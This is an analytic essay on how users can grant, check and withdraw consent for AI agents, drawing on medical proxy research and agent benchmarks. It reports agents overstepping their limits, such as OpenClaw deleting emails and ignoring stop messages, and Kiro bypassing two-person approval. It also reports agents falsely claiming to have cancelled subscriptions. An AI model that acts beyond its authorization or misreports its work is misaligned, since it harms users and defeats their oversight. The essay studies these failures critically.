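### From documents to conversations

Supporters of advance care planning, the wider practice that includes living wills, reply that it has shifted from forms to continuing conversations that prepare patients and a proxy, the person who will decide for them (McMahan, Hickman and Sudore, 2024, *What Clinicians and Researchers Should Know*). Planning reduced distress among proxies in almost all the trials that measured it, a result many patients hope for.

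Advance care planning has done less to get patients the treatment they wanted. Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021), in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, cite five large trials, with more than 15,000 patients in total, that found no meaningful difference in whether care matched patients' goals. McMahan and colleagues accept that trials have rarely shown this benefit, but they blame poor measurement, since researchers often had to reconstruct a patient's goals from old records. Their complaint is fair, but the benefit remains unproven. Malhotra (2024), in *Reimagining and rebranding advance care planning*, reports that the evidence for better-matched care comes only from studies of people who were about to die. Those patients were deciding about a situation they were already in, or nearly in.

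Morrison and colleagues recommend naming a trusted proxy and focusing on decisions as they arise. Proxies still predict only about 68% of patients' choices correctly, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*. Morrison and colleagues also warn that documents can replace conversation, as when overwhelmed hospitals followed written directives during the COVID-19 pandemic instead of talking to patients or their proxies. An agent could make the same mistake more easily, and with less excuse, because its user is nearly always available to answer a question.

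### Which rules to set in advance

Flat prohibitions are the best-supported kind of advance rule. Auriemma and colleagues found that refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. Fagerlin and Schneider, who oppose living wills, would still consider recommending one to a patient whose crisis is near and whose preferences are specific and strong. A rule such as "Never read my private messages" can meet that description, and the user can set it knowing only that they want none of the actions it covers. A prohibition fails when it covers too much. A patient who refused a ventilator because of lung cancer might want one for a few days to survive a treatable heart problem. Similarly, a user who forbids all deletions will have to delete duplicates by hand.

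Spending limits are promising for a different reason. A user who sets a daily limit knows the most they can lose that day, without having to foresee what the agent will buy. Yan's participants could not set a limit, and one would not have separated the purchases they wanted from those they didn't. The airport ride they needed cost $35, more than either the insurance or the lounge pass, so a cap of $40 per purchase would have allowed all three. A cap of $40 for the whole day could have done worse, though it would have kept the loss to $40 at most. In one of the two orders that Yan used, the insurance came before the ride. An agent that bought everything the daily cap permitted would have paid for the insurance, been unable to afford the ride, and then bought the lounge pass, leaving its user with $37 of extras and no ride to the airport.

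General values work worst as advance rules because someone still has to decide what they mean in each case. McMahan and colleagues suggest asking patients which wishes a proxy may adapt to circumstances and which they never want changed. An agent could ask its user the same question about each setting. A user might mark "never post publicly" as fixed and "my time matters more than my money" as a guide. The agent may then follow the guide when it books flights, but should check with the user before applying it to their mother's birthday.

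## Delegated consent: how well others, human or machine, decide for us

An agent that checks with its user before applying a value to a new kind of choice still takes up the user's time, unless the user lets someone or something else answer. If the agent proposes buying the $110 hamper, the user's sister, who knows their mother, could approve it. So could an organization with a duty to put the user's interests ahead of its own. A program could also decide, by predicting what the user would say or by judging whether the purchase is acceptable.

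Each of these delegates has a weakness. The sister means well but may guess wrong. The organization may be loyal but know very little about this particular user. A program that predicts the user's answers may be accurate but still serve a shop's interests. A program that judges actions, such as the automated review that blocks most dangerous commands in Claude Code, would allow the hamper because it is not dangerous.

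### How well relatives know what patients want

Medicine has the best evidence on human delegates. When a patient cannot decide, most American states have doctors turn to a proxy, either someone the patient named or the next of kin. The proxy is supposed to decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment. To test how well proxies do this, researchers ask patients which treatments they would want in a hypothetical illness, then separately ask their proxies to predict the answers.

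The 68% accuracy figure comes from 16 such studies, in which 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies gave 19,526 matched answers. Over 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives a plausible range of 63% to 72% for the average. It also reports that proxies were more accurate on scenarios about the patient's current health (79%) than on scenarios about dementia (58%), where the patient's past decisions are presumably less of a guide.

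Shalowitz and colleagues found that proxies chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and that proxies who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who had not. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such discussions seem only to make proxies less likely to answer that they don't know, which would mean that they guess more often but no more accurately.

Averages also hide the direction of the mistakes. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 pairs, asked about four decisions after a stroke. The table's third column shows how often a proxy would have been right by always giving the answer most patients gave. I calculated that column and the last row from the study's other figures.

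| Would the patient want... | Proxies correct | Correct with the commonest answer | Wrongly predicted "no" | Wrongly predicted "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a clot-dissolving drug, instead of no treatment? | 96% | 97.5% | 4 | 4 |
| a procedure to remove the clot, instead of the drug? | 87% | 90.5% | 17 | 9 |
| to join a standard trial, instead of taking the drug? | 74% | 78.5% | 34 | 18 |
| to join a trial that adapts as results come in? | 49% | 58% | 59 | 43 |

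Proxies refused something the patient would have accepted 114 times, and accepted something the patient would have refused 74 times. For an agent, a wrong refusal usually does less harm, since the user can still buy a declined item later. Moorman and Carr (2007), in *Spouses’ Effectiveness as End-of-Life Health Care Surrogates*, separate overtreatment, undertreatment and "do not know" for this kind of reason. Anyone testing a delegate for an agent should likewise separate wrong acceptances, wrong refusals and "do not know" answers.

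The third column is more troubling, because in all four cases a stranger who knew only what most patients want would have judged the patient's wishes more accurately than the patient's own proxy. These proxies were about as loyal as any delegate could be, so loyalty evidently isn't enough for a delegate to know what the patient wants.

### Predicting a patient's choice by computer

Shalowitz and colleagues tried replacing the proxy with a rule based on American opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and does not want it otherwise. In the scenarios where it applied, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and proxies 78.4%. Both figures exceed the 68% accuracy of proxies across all scenarios, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

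David Wendler, one of the bioethicists behind this work, later proposed a "patient preference predictor" with fellow bioethicist Annette Rid. It would also use facts such as the patient's age, sex and religion. Critics objected that it would treat patients as members of a group. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed training a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and perhaps even purchases. Doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what the patient would want. It would also estimate how certain the patient was and how much they would want their family involved.

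*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction (2025)*, published in *NEJM AI*, followed with a prototype that used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that medical records would probably contain, and a third added personal preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' partners. The comparison with partners is more informative than the accuracy alone, because 70.6% would be unimpressive if, say, 65% of participants had given the same answer. The prototype covered only one decision and didn't use the language model that Earp and colleagues have in mind.

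Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, expect better results from language models. They cite simulations of 1,052 people, based on two-hour interviews, that predicted survey answers with 85% accuracy, and suggest that similar accuracy in medicine would far exceed what most proxies achieve. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations matched 0.85 × 80% = 68% of answers, the same as the proxies. The two figures aren't really comparable, though, because survey questions often have more than two possible answers, which makes them harder to predict.

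Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted a patient preference predictor 18 years after one was first proposed. They blame the design, which imitates a living will by producing a few general preferences and ignores the setting, the timing and the people involved.

### Predicting what users will let an agent see

Permission decisions are easier to predict, since an agent's user makes many similar ones and can say whether a prediction was right. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant. Participants read short scenarios, such as a request to retrieve last year's tax details, and decided whether the assistant could share each piece of data with a tool. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time",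 "no, but ask me next time" or "never". In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant asked for some data it didn't need.

Participants' choices depended heavily on the subject. They chose "always" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. Their choices also depended on the tool. For travel, they trusted a calendar more readily than a cloud drive, which in these scenarios held passport scans and visas. People who used AI more or were more familiar with it tended to share more, and older people chose "always" less often. Most participants were fairly consistent within a subject, and their answers often resembled other people's.

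Wu and colleagues' predictor gives a language model the user's past decisions, some personal details, and the decisions of people who have answered similarly. They tested it on 7,563 decisions. People had chosen to allow in 5,244 of them, so a program that always allowed would have been right 69.3% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of requests decided |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 69.3% | 100% |
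| Predictor with no past decisions | 66.9% | 100% |
| Predictor with decisions from 1 to 4 tasks | 77.7% | 100% |
| Predictor with all available past decisions | 85.1% | 100% |
| The same, only when highly confident | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Without a history of the user's decisions, the predictor was less accurate than allowing every request, but safer, because allowing every request shares all the data that people want to keep private. A few past decisions helped considerably. With the full history, the predictor would share data against the user's wishes in about 47 of 1,000 similar requests and needlessly withhold it in about 103.

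Wu and colleagues would send a request back to the user when the predictor's confidence is low. With the strict threshold in the last row, the predictor would decide 259 of the 1,000 requests, get about 15 wrong, and leave 741 for the user, a modest reduction in prompts. A looser threshold would reduce prompts further but cause more mistakes. A company could set the threshold separately for finance and for film recommendations.

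The test also left out the requests that people least wanted to delegate. It counted only "always" and "never" as correct answers, but on average participants gave one of these for only about 45% of requests. For the rest, they asked the assistant to check again next time. A program that predicted their answer instead of checking would disregard that choice, even if the prediction were accurate.

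Accuracy also varied between users, averaging 97.6% for the fifth of users the predictor predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. For one user, who generally shared data about travel, health and the home but not about money, shopping or social life, the predictor was right 49% of the time. Those distinctions are sensible, and a person who draws them has more reason than most to want a delegate that respects them. Accuracy was also low for payment details, at 59.1%, mostly because the predictor refused requests that users would have allowed.

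### What people want to hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults on how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area. On a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. People wanted to hand over the whole task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%.

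People who trusted the AI more, had used AI for the task before, or expected to save money wanted to delegate more. Those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate less. So a user may want to make a photo book themselves, even if an agent could choose the pictures perfectly.

Wheeler and colleagues describe a common preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an assistant to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming". But only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override. The question was about how the AI should do the task, so others may have taken their final say for granted. The sample also liked AI more than the public does, with 62% reporting a positive attitude. The answers show fairly well which tasks people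 would rather do themselves, but are weaker evidence about how often people want to be asked for approval.

### When a prediction can stand in for a yes

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, would rank a user's own decision above a program's predictions even if the program could predict the user's answers perfectly. They defend the usual ranking in medicine: ask the patient if possible, otherwise follow what the patient said or wrote beforehand, otherwise infer what they would want, and if nothing is known, do what is best for them. Their two reasons are that a statement is better evidence than an inference and that choosing is an act. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". Signing a directive changes what doctors may do, whereas a prediction only gives them information.

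The second reason would hold however accurate the predictions became. If a neighbor takes your car because they correctly predict that you would have lent it, you can still complain that they didn't ask, because they made a decision that you had the right to make.

Earp and colleagues largely accept the ranking. In a 2026 paper that replies to every published criticism they could find, they defend computer prediction for patients who cannot be asked and have left no clear instructions. A doctor who rejects the computer's guess about such a patient must rely on a relative's guess or their own, so it is unfair to demand certainty from the computer alone. Earp and colleagues also want the computer's use to be optional and people to remain responsible for the decision.

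This is a good answer for an unconscious patient, but it doesn't apply to someone who can be reached by phone. The agent can ask that person, and both sides rank asking first.

A defender of prediction could reply that asking users often gets a poor answer. In Yan's experiment, people who had set their own rules approved two thirds of the overreach when the agent asked. A good predictor might match what they want on reflection better than their hurried clicks do. If so, that is a reason for a user to choose a predictor, but it doesn't justify a company installing one without asking.

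If you tell a neighbor, "Take the car whenever you think I wouldn't mind," they have your permission and only have to predict when it applies. A user can likewise tell an agent, "Buy whatever you think I would choose, up to $120." If the agent then buys a hamper when the user would have preferred a photo book, it has chosen badly, but it was authorized to choose. Without that instruction, even a perfect choice would be unauthorized. The critics are right that predicting a user would agree is not the same as having their consent. But users can consent to an agent acting on such predictions, provided they know roughly what it will decide and how much it could cost them.

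People may also refuse to be predicted. Earp and colleagues discuss an objection by the philosopher Mainz that people have preferences about how others predict their preferences. Someone might accept a forecast based on their past purchases but not one based on their private messages. "Ask me next time" is a similar preference, and an agent should treat it as a refusal to be predicted for that kind of request.

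When the user is available, an agent can test its predictions by picking some decisions at random and asking the user what they would choose, which is impossible with an unconscious patient. It needs to ask before revealing its prediction, because people tend to go along with an answer that an agent has already recommended. Ten questions a month give 120 in a year. If the predictor is right in 90% of them, its true accuracy is probably between about 85% and 95%.

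Earp and colleagues agree with another critic, Schwan, that a delegate should aim to predict a patient's deeper values, not what they would actually choose. A morbid fear of needles should not keep medicine from an unconscious patient who would want to recover. Applying this to users is riskier. Wu and colleagues found that when participants wrongly believed a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A program that copies such decisions would repeat the mistake, but to correct them it would first have to determine which ones were mistakes. The user can settle this if the program asks, "The airline doesn't need your passport number for this flight. Send it anyway?"

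### Authority and loyalty in law

In *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, Rida (2025) explains how European rules on agency, which govern people who act for others, would apply to software. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it is only a means by which someone expresses their will. A purchase binds the user if it falls within the authority they gave. If it doesn't, the seller generally cannot hold the user to it unless the seller had good reason to believe that the agent had authority.

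Sellers therefore need a way to check. The European Union's digital identity wallet is designed to hold electronic statements that businesses can verify, and Rida gives the example "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y". Such a statement can set a spending cap, an expiry date and a list of permitted actions. It would give the shop proof and the user a limit that the shop can see. In December 2025, Rida expected the system to arrive only gradually.

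The wallet records which actions are permitted (*A*) but not the value settings (*w*). A shop can verify that the agent may spend €100 on a present, but the hamper and the photo book both pass that check. If the agent ranks the hamper first because the shop pays it a commission, the purchase is still within the agent's authority.

Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* distinguishes agents that work for you from agents that work on you, for example by steering you toward products with higher margins. It calls for agents with a strong "duty of loyalty" and expects that builders will have to prove their agents are loyal. The duty would have to fall on a company, because software without legal personality can't be sued. Rida similarly places responsibility on the businesses that design the interface or supply the tool when something has tainted a user's consent.

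Providers' need for revenue makes it harder to keep agents loyal to users. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, the median amount people would pay to automate a task was $5 a month, and about 30% of answers were zero. If users pay little, a provider has more reason to take commissions from shops. A law could forbid commissions or require agents to ignore them, but someone would have to check compliance.

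### Who chooses the delegate?

A skeptic can point out that the user must still choose a delegate, and that delegates differ in what they value. One might save money and another favor local shops. If people can't foresee what "time saver" will do, they may not foresee what "Loyal Shopper" will do either. They could ask a consumer organization to recommend a delegate, but choosing the organization raises the same problem.

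The usual reply is that choosing one delegate is easier than making thousands of separate choices. Someone who answers ten prompts a day and spends 30 seconds on each uses about 30 hours a year. They could spend three hours a year comparing delegates and still save 27. The regress also does no harm if each step requires less knowledge than the one before. Most people can choose a doctor more sensibly than a drug, because doctors have licenses, reputations and former patients.

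But the evidence on proxies gives reason to doubt that people choose well. Proxies whom patients named themselves predicted the patients' wishes no better than next of kin did. The patients may have had a good reason other than accuracy for their choice, such as wanting someone they trusted to be with them. Telling people about accuracy can change what they want. In a study cited by Earp and colleagues (2024), only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often don't know what the patient would prefer. A person choosing a delegate for an agent should therefore see how often the delegate matches the wishes of people like them, and in which kinds of decision it does worst.

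Choosing a delegate once also puts more at stake than approving each purchase. A careless approval may waste the price of one hamper, while a biased delegate could affect any purchase for years. Suppose that in 3% of purchases, the delegate picks a shop because it pays the delegate a commission. A user who buys 100 things a year would see about three such purchases, and all of them would look plausible. An outside auditor could run the same 10,000 errands twice, changing only which shops pay a commission, and would find that about 300 choices changed. Users can't run this test themselves, so choosing once is safer only if auditors have access to the delegate and publish what they find.

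Users also need to be able to revoke consent, because they find out whether a delegate's choices suit them by using it. An auditor can establish that a delegate takes no commissions and picks the cheaper present in 14 errands out of 20, but not whether 14 is right for a particular user. After two years, the delegate may know the user's sizes, their friends' birthdays and a good deal about their taste. If users can't take that record to a competitor, switching means answering thousands of questions again, and many will stay with a delegate they would no longer choose.

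## Studies of whether agents keep to what users authorized

Switching to a new agent helps only if the old one stops acting, and every other setting also works only if the agent follows it. A user who understands the rule "never delete anything without asking me", chooses it freely and remembers choosing it has met every condition for valid consent, but the agent can still break the rule and delete their email.

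In February 2026, Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of alignment and safety research for superintelligence, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. It had worked well on a small practice inbox. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The real inbox was so large that the agent had to compact its working memory, replacing the earlier conversation with a shorter version. That version omitted the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.

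Yue sent four messages from her phone in about four minutes, first asking what was going on and then telling the agent to stop. It continued until she ran to the computer and ended the program. By then more than 200 emails were gone, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The agent later apologized and promised it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

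OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the agent as ignoring Yue's rule. But by Yue's account, the agent had lost the rule before it started, so a more obedient model might have done the same. The lost rule doesn't explain why the agent failed to stop when told to. It either didn't read the stop messages while it was working or read them and kept going. The agent's promise offers little reassurance, because it would presumably store the promise in the same kind of memory as the rule it lost.

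### Instructions and enforced limits

Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against other requests. Yue meant to remove deletion from the set of permitted actions, *A*, but her instruction only gave the agent a reason not to delete, and deletion remained possible. An enforced limit works outside the model. If the mail account had let the agent read and label messages but not delete them, an agent that forgot the instruction would have received an error message and deleted nothing.

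Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, compared asking agents to stop with forcing them to stop, using models that are now old. Agents were checking the health of a server when a message told them to halt. Two OpenAI models kept going in all 40 runs, even in the 20 where they acknowledged the message. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. When the program running the agent watched for the halt message and ended the session itself, all 120 runs stopped. Newer models may well be better at stopping when asked, but an enforced stop doesn't depend on the model complying.

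A product that enforces approvals can still do something the user didn't approve. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for three agent products, all about flaws that the makers have since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had left out. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after the facts had changed, as when someone approved a script and its contents changed before it ran.

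An agent can also inherit someone else's authority. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to live systems. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro used an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug in December 2025, which let it bypass that requirement. It then deleted and rebuilt part of the system, taking a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

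Value settings are much harder to enforce. A payment card can check the price of a purchase, but it can't check whether the agent gave a preference the weight the user set, so the user has to rely on the instruction alone.

### Overreach under ordinary pressure

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents overreach when the user's words are the only limit on them. They collected 44 documented cases from social media, news reports, legal documents and research. For each, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions went beyond it. In one case, a user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but the agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

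The researchers rebuilt these cases on simulated services, then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure to make 286 tasks. In every task, the agent was able to take the forbidden action but could finish without it. A language model played the user, replying only when the agent asked and refusing anything outside the instruction.

One study tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it running. Agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with averages for the four models ranging from 15.4% to 23.7%. Among combinations of model, effort and harness, the lowest rate was 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, with GLM 5.3. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so users cannot infer from a satisfactory result that the agent kept to its instructions.

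Zhang and colleagues infer that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overreach in one of them. I think that inference is too strong, because every task was based on a known failure and contained something that pushed the agent to repeat it. Ordinary errands may be much safer. The benchmark is better evidence of how agents respond under such pressure. The table shows some ordinary pressures, with examples I made up.

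| Pressure on the agent | Example |
|---|---|
| Vague scope | "Tidy my inbox" doesn't say how far to go |
| An old instruction that still seems to apply | "Always take the cheapest room", typed when the user was short of money |
| Conflicting permissions | A standing rule allows presents up to $120, but today's message says to spend nothing this week |
| Too much material | "Leave my sister's messages alone" comes before 5,000 emails |
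| Something tempting nearby | An overdue bill lies next to the invoice the user wants |
| An inconvenient proper route | Returning an item takes six forms, and disputing the charge takes one click |
| Persuasion | A shop's chat assistant says that everyone adds the warranty |

Some tasks instead contained malicious instructions that an outsider had planted. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious pressure. One likely reason is that companies train models to distrust planted instructions, whereas an old request from the real user looks legitimate.

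Agents did not clearly overreach less when the forbidden action would do direct harm. In another 91 pairs, they overreached in 17.9% of runs when it would and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be chance. They also overreached about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low (19.3%).

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached less often, in 14.0% of runs compared with 21.6%. Asking may have prevented some overreach, but agents may also ask mainly when a limit is easy to see. The simulated user refused every forbidden action, while real people approve much of the overreach that agents propose.

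The benchmark counted only the listed actions as overreach, so it could miss other kinds. Judges could also disagree about the listed actions. In one task, a user told the agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human judge thought this exceeded the instruction, but the AI judge did not.

### What users report

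Reports from users cover real tasks, which simulations can't fully reproduce. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and found 6,623 descriptions of agents failing to do delegated work as the user expected. Wang and colleagues classified 695 incidents involving agents or chatbots from two public databases, and an incident could fall into more than one category.

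| Failure | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 863 | Reddit |
| Departing from the expected or approved plan | 763 | Reddit |
| Acting outside the task | 498 | Reddit |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 276 | Reddit |
| Asking needlessly | 81 | Reddit |
| Going beyond what the user had delegated | 261 | Incident databases |
| Behavior drifting over repeated use | 56 | Incident databases |
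| Authority outliving its purpose | 44 | Incident databases |
| Continuing despite an attempt to stop it or hand over to a person | 42 | Incident databases |

Complaints about agents that acted without asking outnumber complaints about needless questions by more than three to one. People are probably more inclined to report a deleted database than an unnecessary prompt, so the ratio doesn't show how much more often agents should ask.

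Mittal and colleagues compared the Reddit posts with a survey of 73 experienced users, who read descriptions of failures and said which they had experienced. The order of the failures on Reddit was almost unrelated to how common they were in the survey (a correlation of 0.03). Users' recall was also unreliable. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody in the study had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure.

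People in the survey expected the failures they rated as most serious to be the hardest to notice. Nobody can post about overreach they haven't noticed, so Reddit probably underrepresents some of the worst cases. Posts like these can show that a failure happens in real use, what forms it takes and how people respond, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many other tasks went without incident.

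Survey participants who had experienced a failure most often chose a new instruction as their long-term remedy (36% of their remedies). Those who had only imagined the failure were more inclined to change the agent's permissions. The experienced users may have preferred instructions because typing a sentence is easier than finding the right setting. But a new instruction is a weak remedy if the agent has just ignored or lost the previous one.

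In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked what users could change. They used a language model to code 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw from its early months, recording whether the agent had met the user's value and which conditions users could set around a run. A value was anything that mattered to the user, including cost and privacy, and a run was one stretch of delegated work.

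| What mattered | What users could change | When | Posts in which the value was met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the agent act without them | What it could reach | Before a run | 77.3% |
| Seeing and approving its work | Approval points and records | Before a run, though requests also arrived during it | 53.9% |
| Cost | The payment plan and resources | Before a run, though costs kept changing during it | 47.9% |
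| Reliability | The model or host | Between runs | 46.9% |
| Limits on access | Files, passwords and networks | At installation | 44.4% |
| Being able to use it at all | The installation itself | At installation | 42.8% |

Users therefore had most of their influence before the agent started. One user installed OpenClaw on a rented server so that it couldn't reach their files. Another let it handle messages to outsiders under one rule, that nothing could be sent without a human involved. Ma and colleagues call this a gate, meaning a limit that holds even when the user isn't watching. After a run, users could read a record of what the agent had done and make changes for the next one.

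Users had much less control during a run. One had set an alert for any message that used 40,000 tokens, the units of text that determine the bill, but messages still went above 100,000. Ma and colleagues recommend a limit that the agent cannot exceed, because an alert comes only after the money is spent. Other users complained that they were asked to approve steps they had already approved, or that requests appeared on a screen they weren't looking at.

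The value was met in only 29.4% of posts about supervising the agent and 10.7% of those about risk. Most of the risk posts described access that users had granted, not damage they had suffered, so the second figure is less alarming than it sounds. The users who wrote these posts were also early adopters of a demanding product. But people willing to install such software are probably better than most at setting limits, so other users would probably have trouble controlling a run too.

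### New models and accumulated memory

Many users who were disappointed with OpenClaw kept the agent but swapped its model, so a different model interpreted the same instructions. A provider's update can also change the model, without the user choosing the change or knowing about it.

The harness can also affect how often an agent overreaches. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in about 14% of runs in two of the three harnesses and 18.9% in the third. A company could therefore change how reliably an agent follows instructions without changing the model or any setting the user can see.

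*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents recognize when they should not act, including when the reason emerges partway through a task, and found that this ability was largely independent of how well they solved tasks. Mittal and colleagues found that failures to follow instructions, plans and expected procedures fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures over 18 months. This suggests that agents are generally getting better at following instructions, but the share may also have fallen because other complaints increased. Reports of agents wasting time and money did become a larger share.

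Memory can change how an agent behaves while the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues describe how ChatGPT began addressing people by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, including people who had switched memory off. In another case, customers of an office vending business run by a Claude agent kept persuading it to cut prices and give things away. After three weeks the agent had set prices to zero and the business was broke. Someone approving the discounts one at a time could have missed that the pricing policy was changing.

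An agent that remembers its user was lenient with one friend who paid late could start treating every debt as optional. The user would never have set that value, and a list of current permissions wouldn't reveal it, but rerunning some of the agent's past tasks might.

### Withdrawing permission partway through a task

Santos-Grueiro tested how agents respond when permission changes after they have started a task. The agents had instructions to make a change only while the approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and some had a tool for checking whether they still had permission. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task without authority. It leaves out runs of Claude Fable 5 that its provider refused to answer.

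| Model | No signal | Notice | Could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The first column doesn't measure disobedience, because in many of these runs the agent had no way to learn of the change. The other two columns show that the three strongest models almost always respected a withdrawal they knew about, much better than the older models did with Munirathinam's halt messages. But only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked whether permission had been withdrawn. Users who revoke a permission should therefore not have to rely on the agent to check.

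The service that carries out an action can check whether the agent still has permission. In a second experiment, agents were to fix a bug and then publish the code, but the owner withdrew permission to publish after the fix without telling them. The same three models published in all 12 runs when the publishing service didn't check for permission. When it did check, none of them could, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent instead published to a test site for which it had separate permission.

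Revoking access to data also has to cover copies of it. Wang and colleagues report that Microsoft's Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. Similarly, withdrawing a personal agent's access to a mailbox would achieve little if summaries of the messages stayed in its memory.

Users also need agents to report honestly what happened. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents could cancel subscriptions on sites that put obstacles in the way, such as an exit survey or an offer to pause. In 440 runs the agent did not cancel the subscription, and in 184 of those it told the user that it had. One very small model accounted for 108 of the false reports, so the rate is weak evidence about leading agents. But whichever model makes the request, users should get confirmation of a cancellation from the company that was charging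 them.

### When consent should lapse

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check permission at the moment an action takes effect. The approval must still be in force, it must cover exactly this action, and the facts it relied on must still be true. Any earlier steps it depended on must be complete, and the branch of work that the action belongs to must not have been cancelled.

Santos-Grueiro's system requires a single approval to meet all of these conditions, because otherwise different approvals could satisfy different conditions. Suppose a user approves a hamper on Monday. On Tuesday the shop changes its contents, and the user approves the new version but then withdraws that approval. A program that checked the conditions separately would find one approval still in force (Monday's) and one that matches the current hamper (Tuesday's). It would buy the hamper, although no approval in force covers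 it.

When one service holds the approvals and another carries out the action, the first can issue a permission that works once and then expires. If it lasts for a time *τ* and each service's clock is within *ε* of the true time, the agent can use it at most

*τ* + 2*ε*

after it was issued. With a one-minute permission and clocks accurate to a second, that is 62 seconds. A user who changes their mind during that time may be too late, so a shorter life gives them more control, at the price of more failed purchases when a shop is slow.

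*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) proposes keeping a map of which permissions depend on which instructions and facts, so that a new instruction affects only the permissions connected to it. If the user lowers the budget for presents, the agent would have to ask again about the hamper but would still have permission for the flight to the wedding.

Value settings need renewal too, though it is harder to say which facts they rely on. Someone who chose $30 an hour while working full time may want a different figure after retiring. How often the agent should ask depends partly on cost. Suppose a review costs the user *c*, the setting has a small chance *λ* of going out of date each month, and an outdated setting costs *h* a month until the next review. With a review every *T* months, the average monthly cost is about

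*c* ÷ *T* + *hλT* ÷ 2,

which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* ÷ *hλ*).

If a review takes two minutes and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, *c* is $1. Suppose a setting has a 2% chance each month of going out of date. It is worth reviewing about every four and a half months if it would then waste $5 a month, and every month if it would waste $100 a month.

Asking users on a fixed schedule should be a fallback. It is better to ask when the agent gets a new permission or its model is updated, and only about the affected settings.

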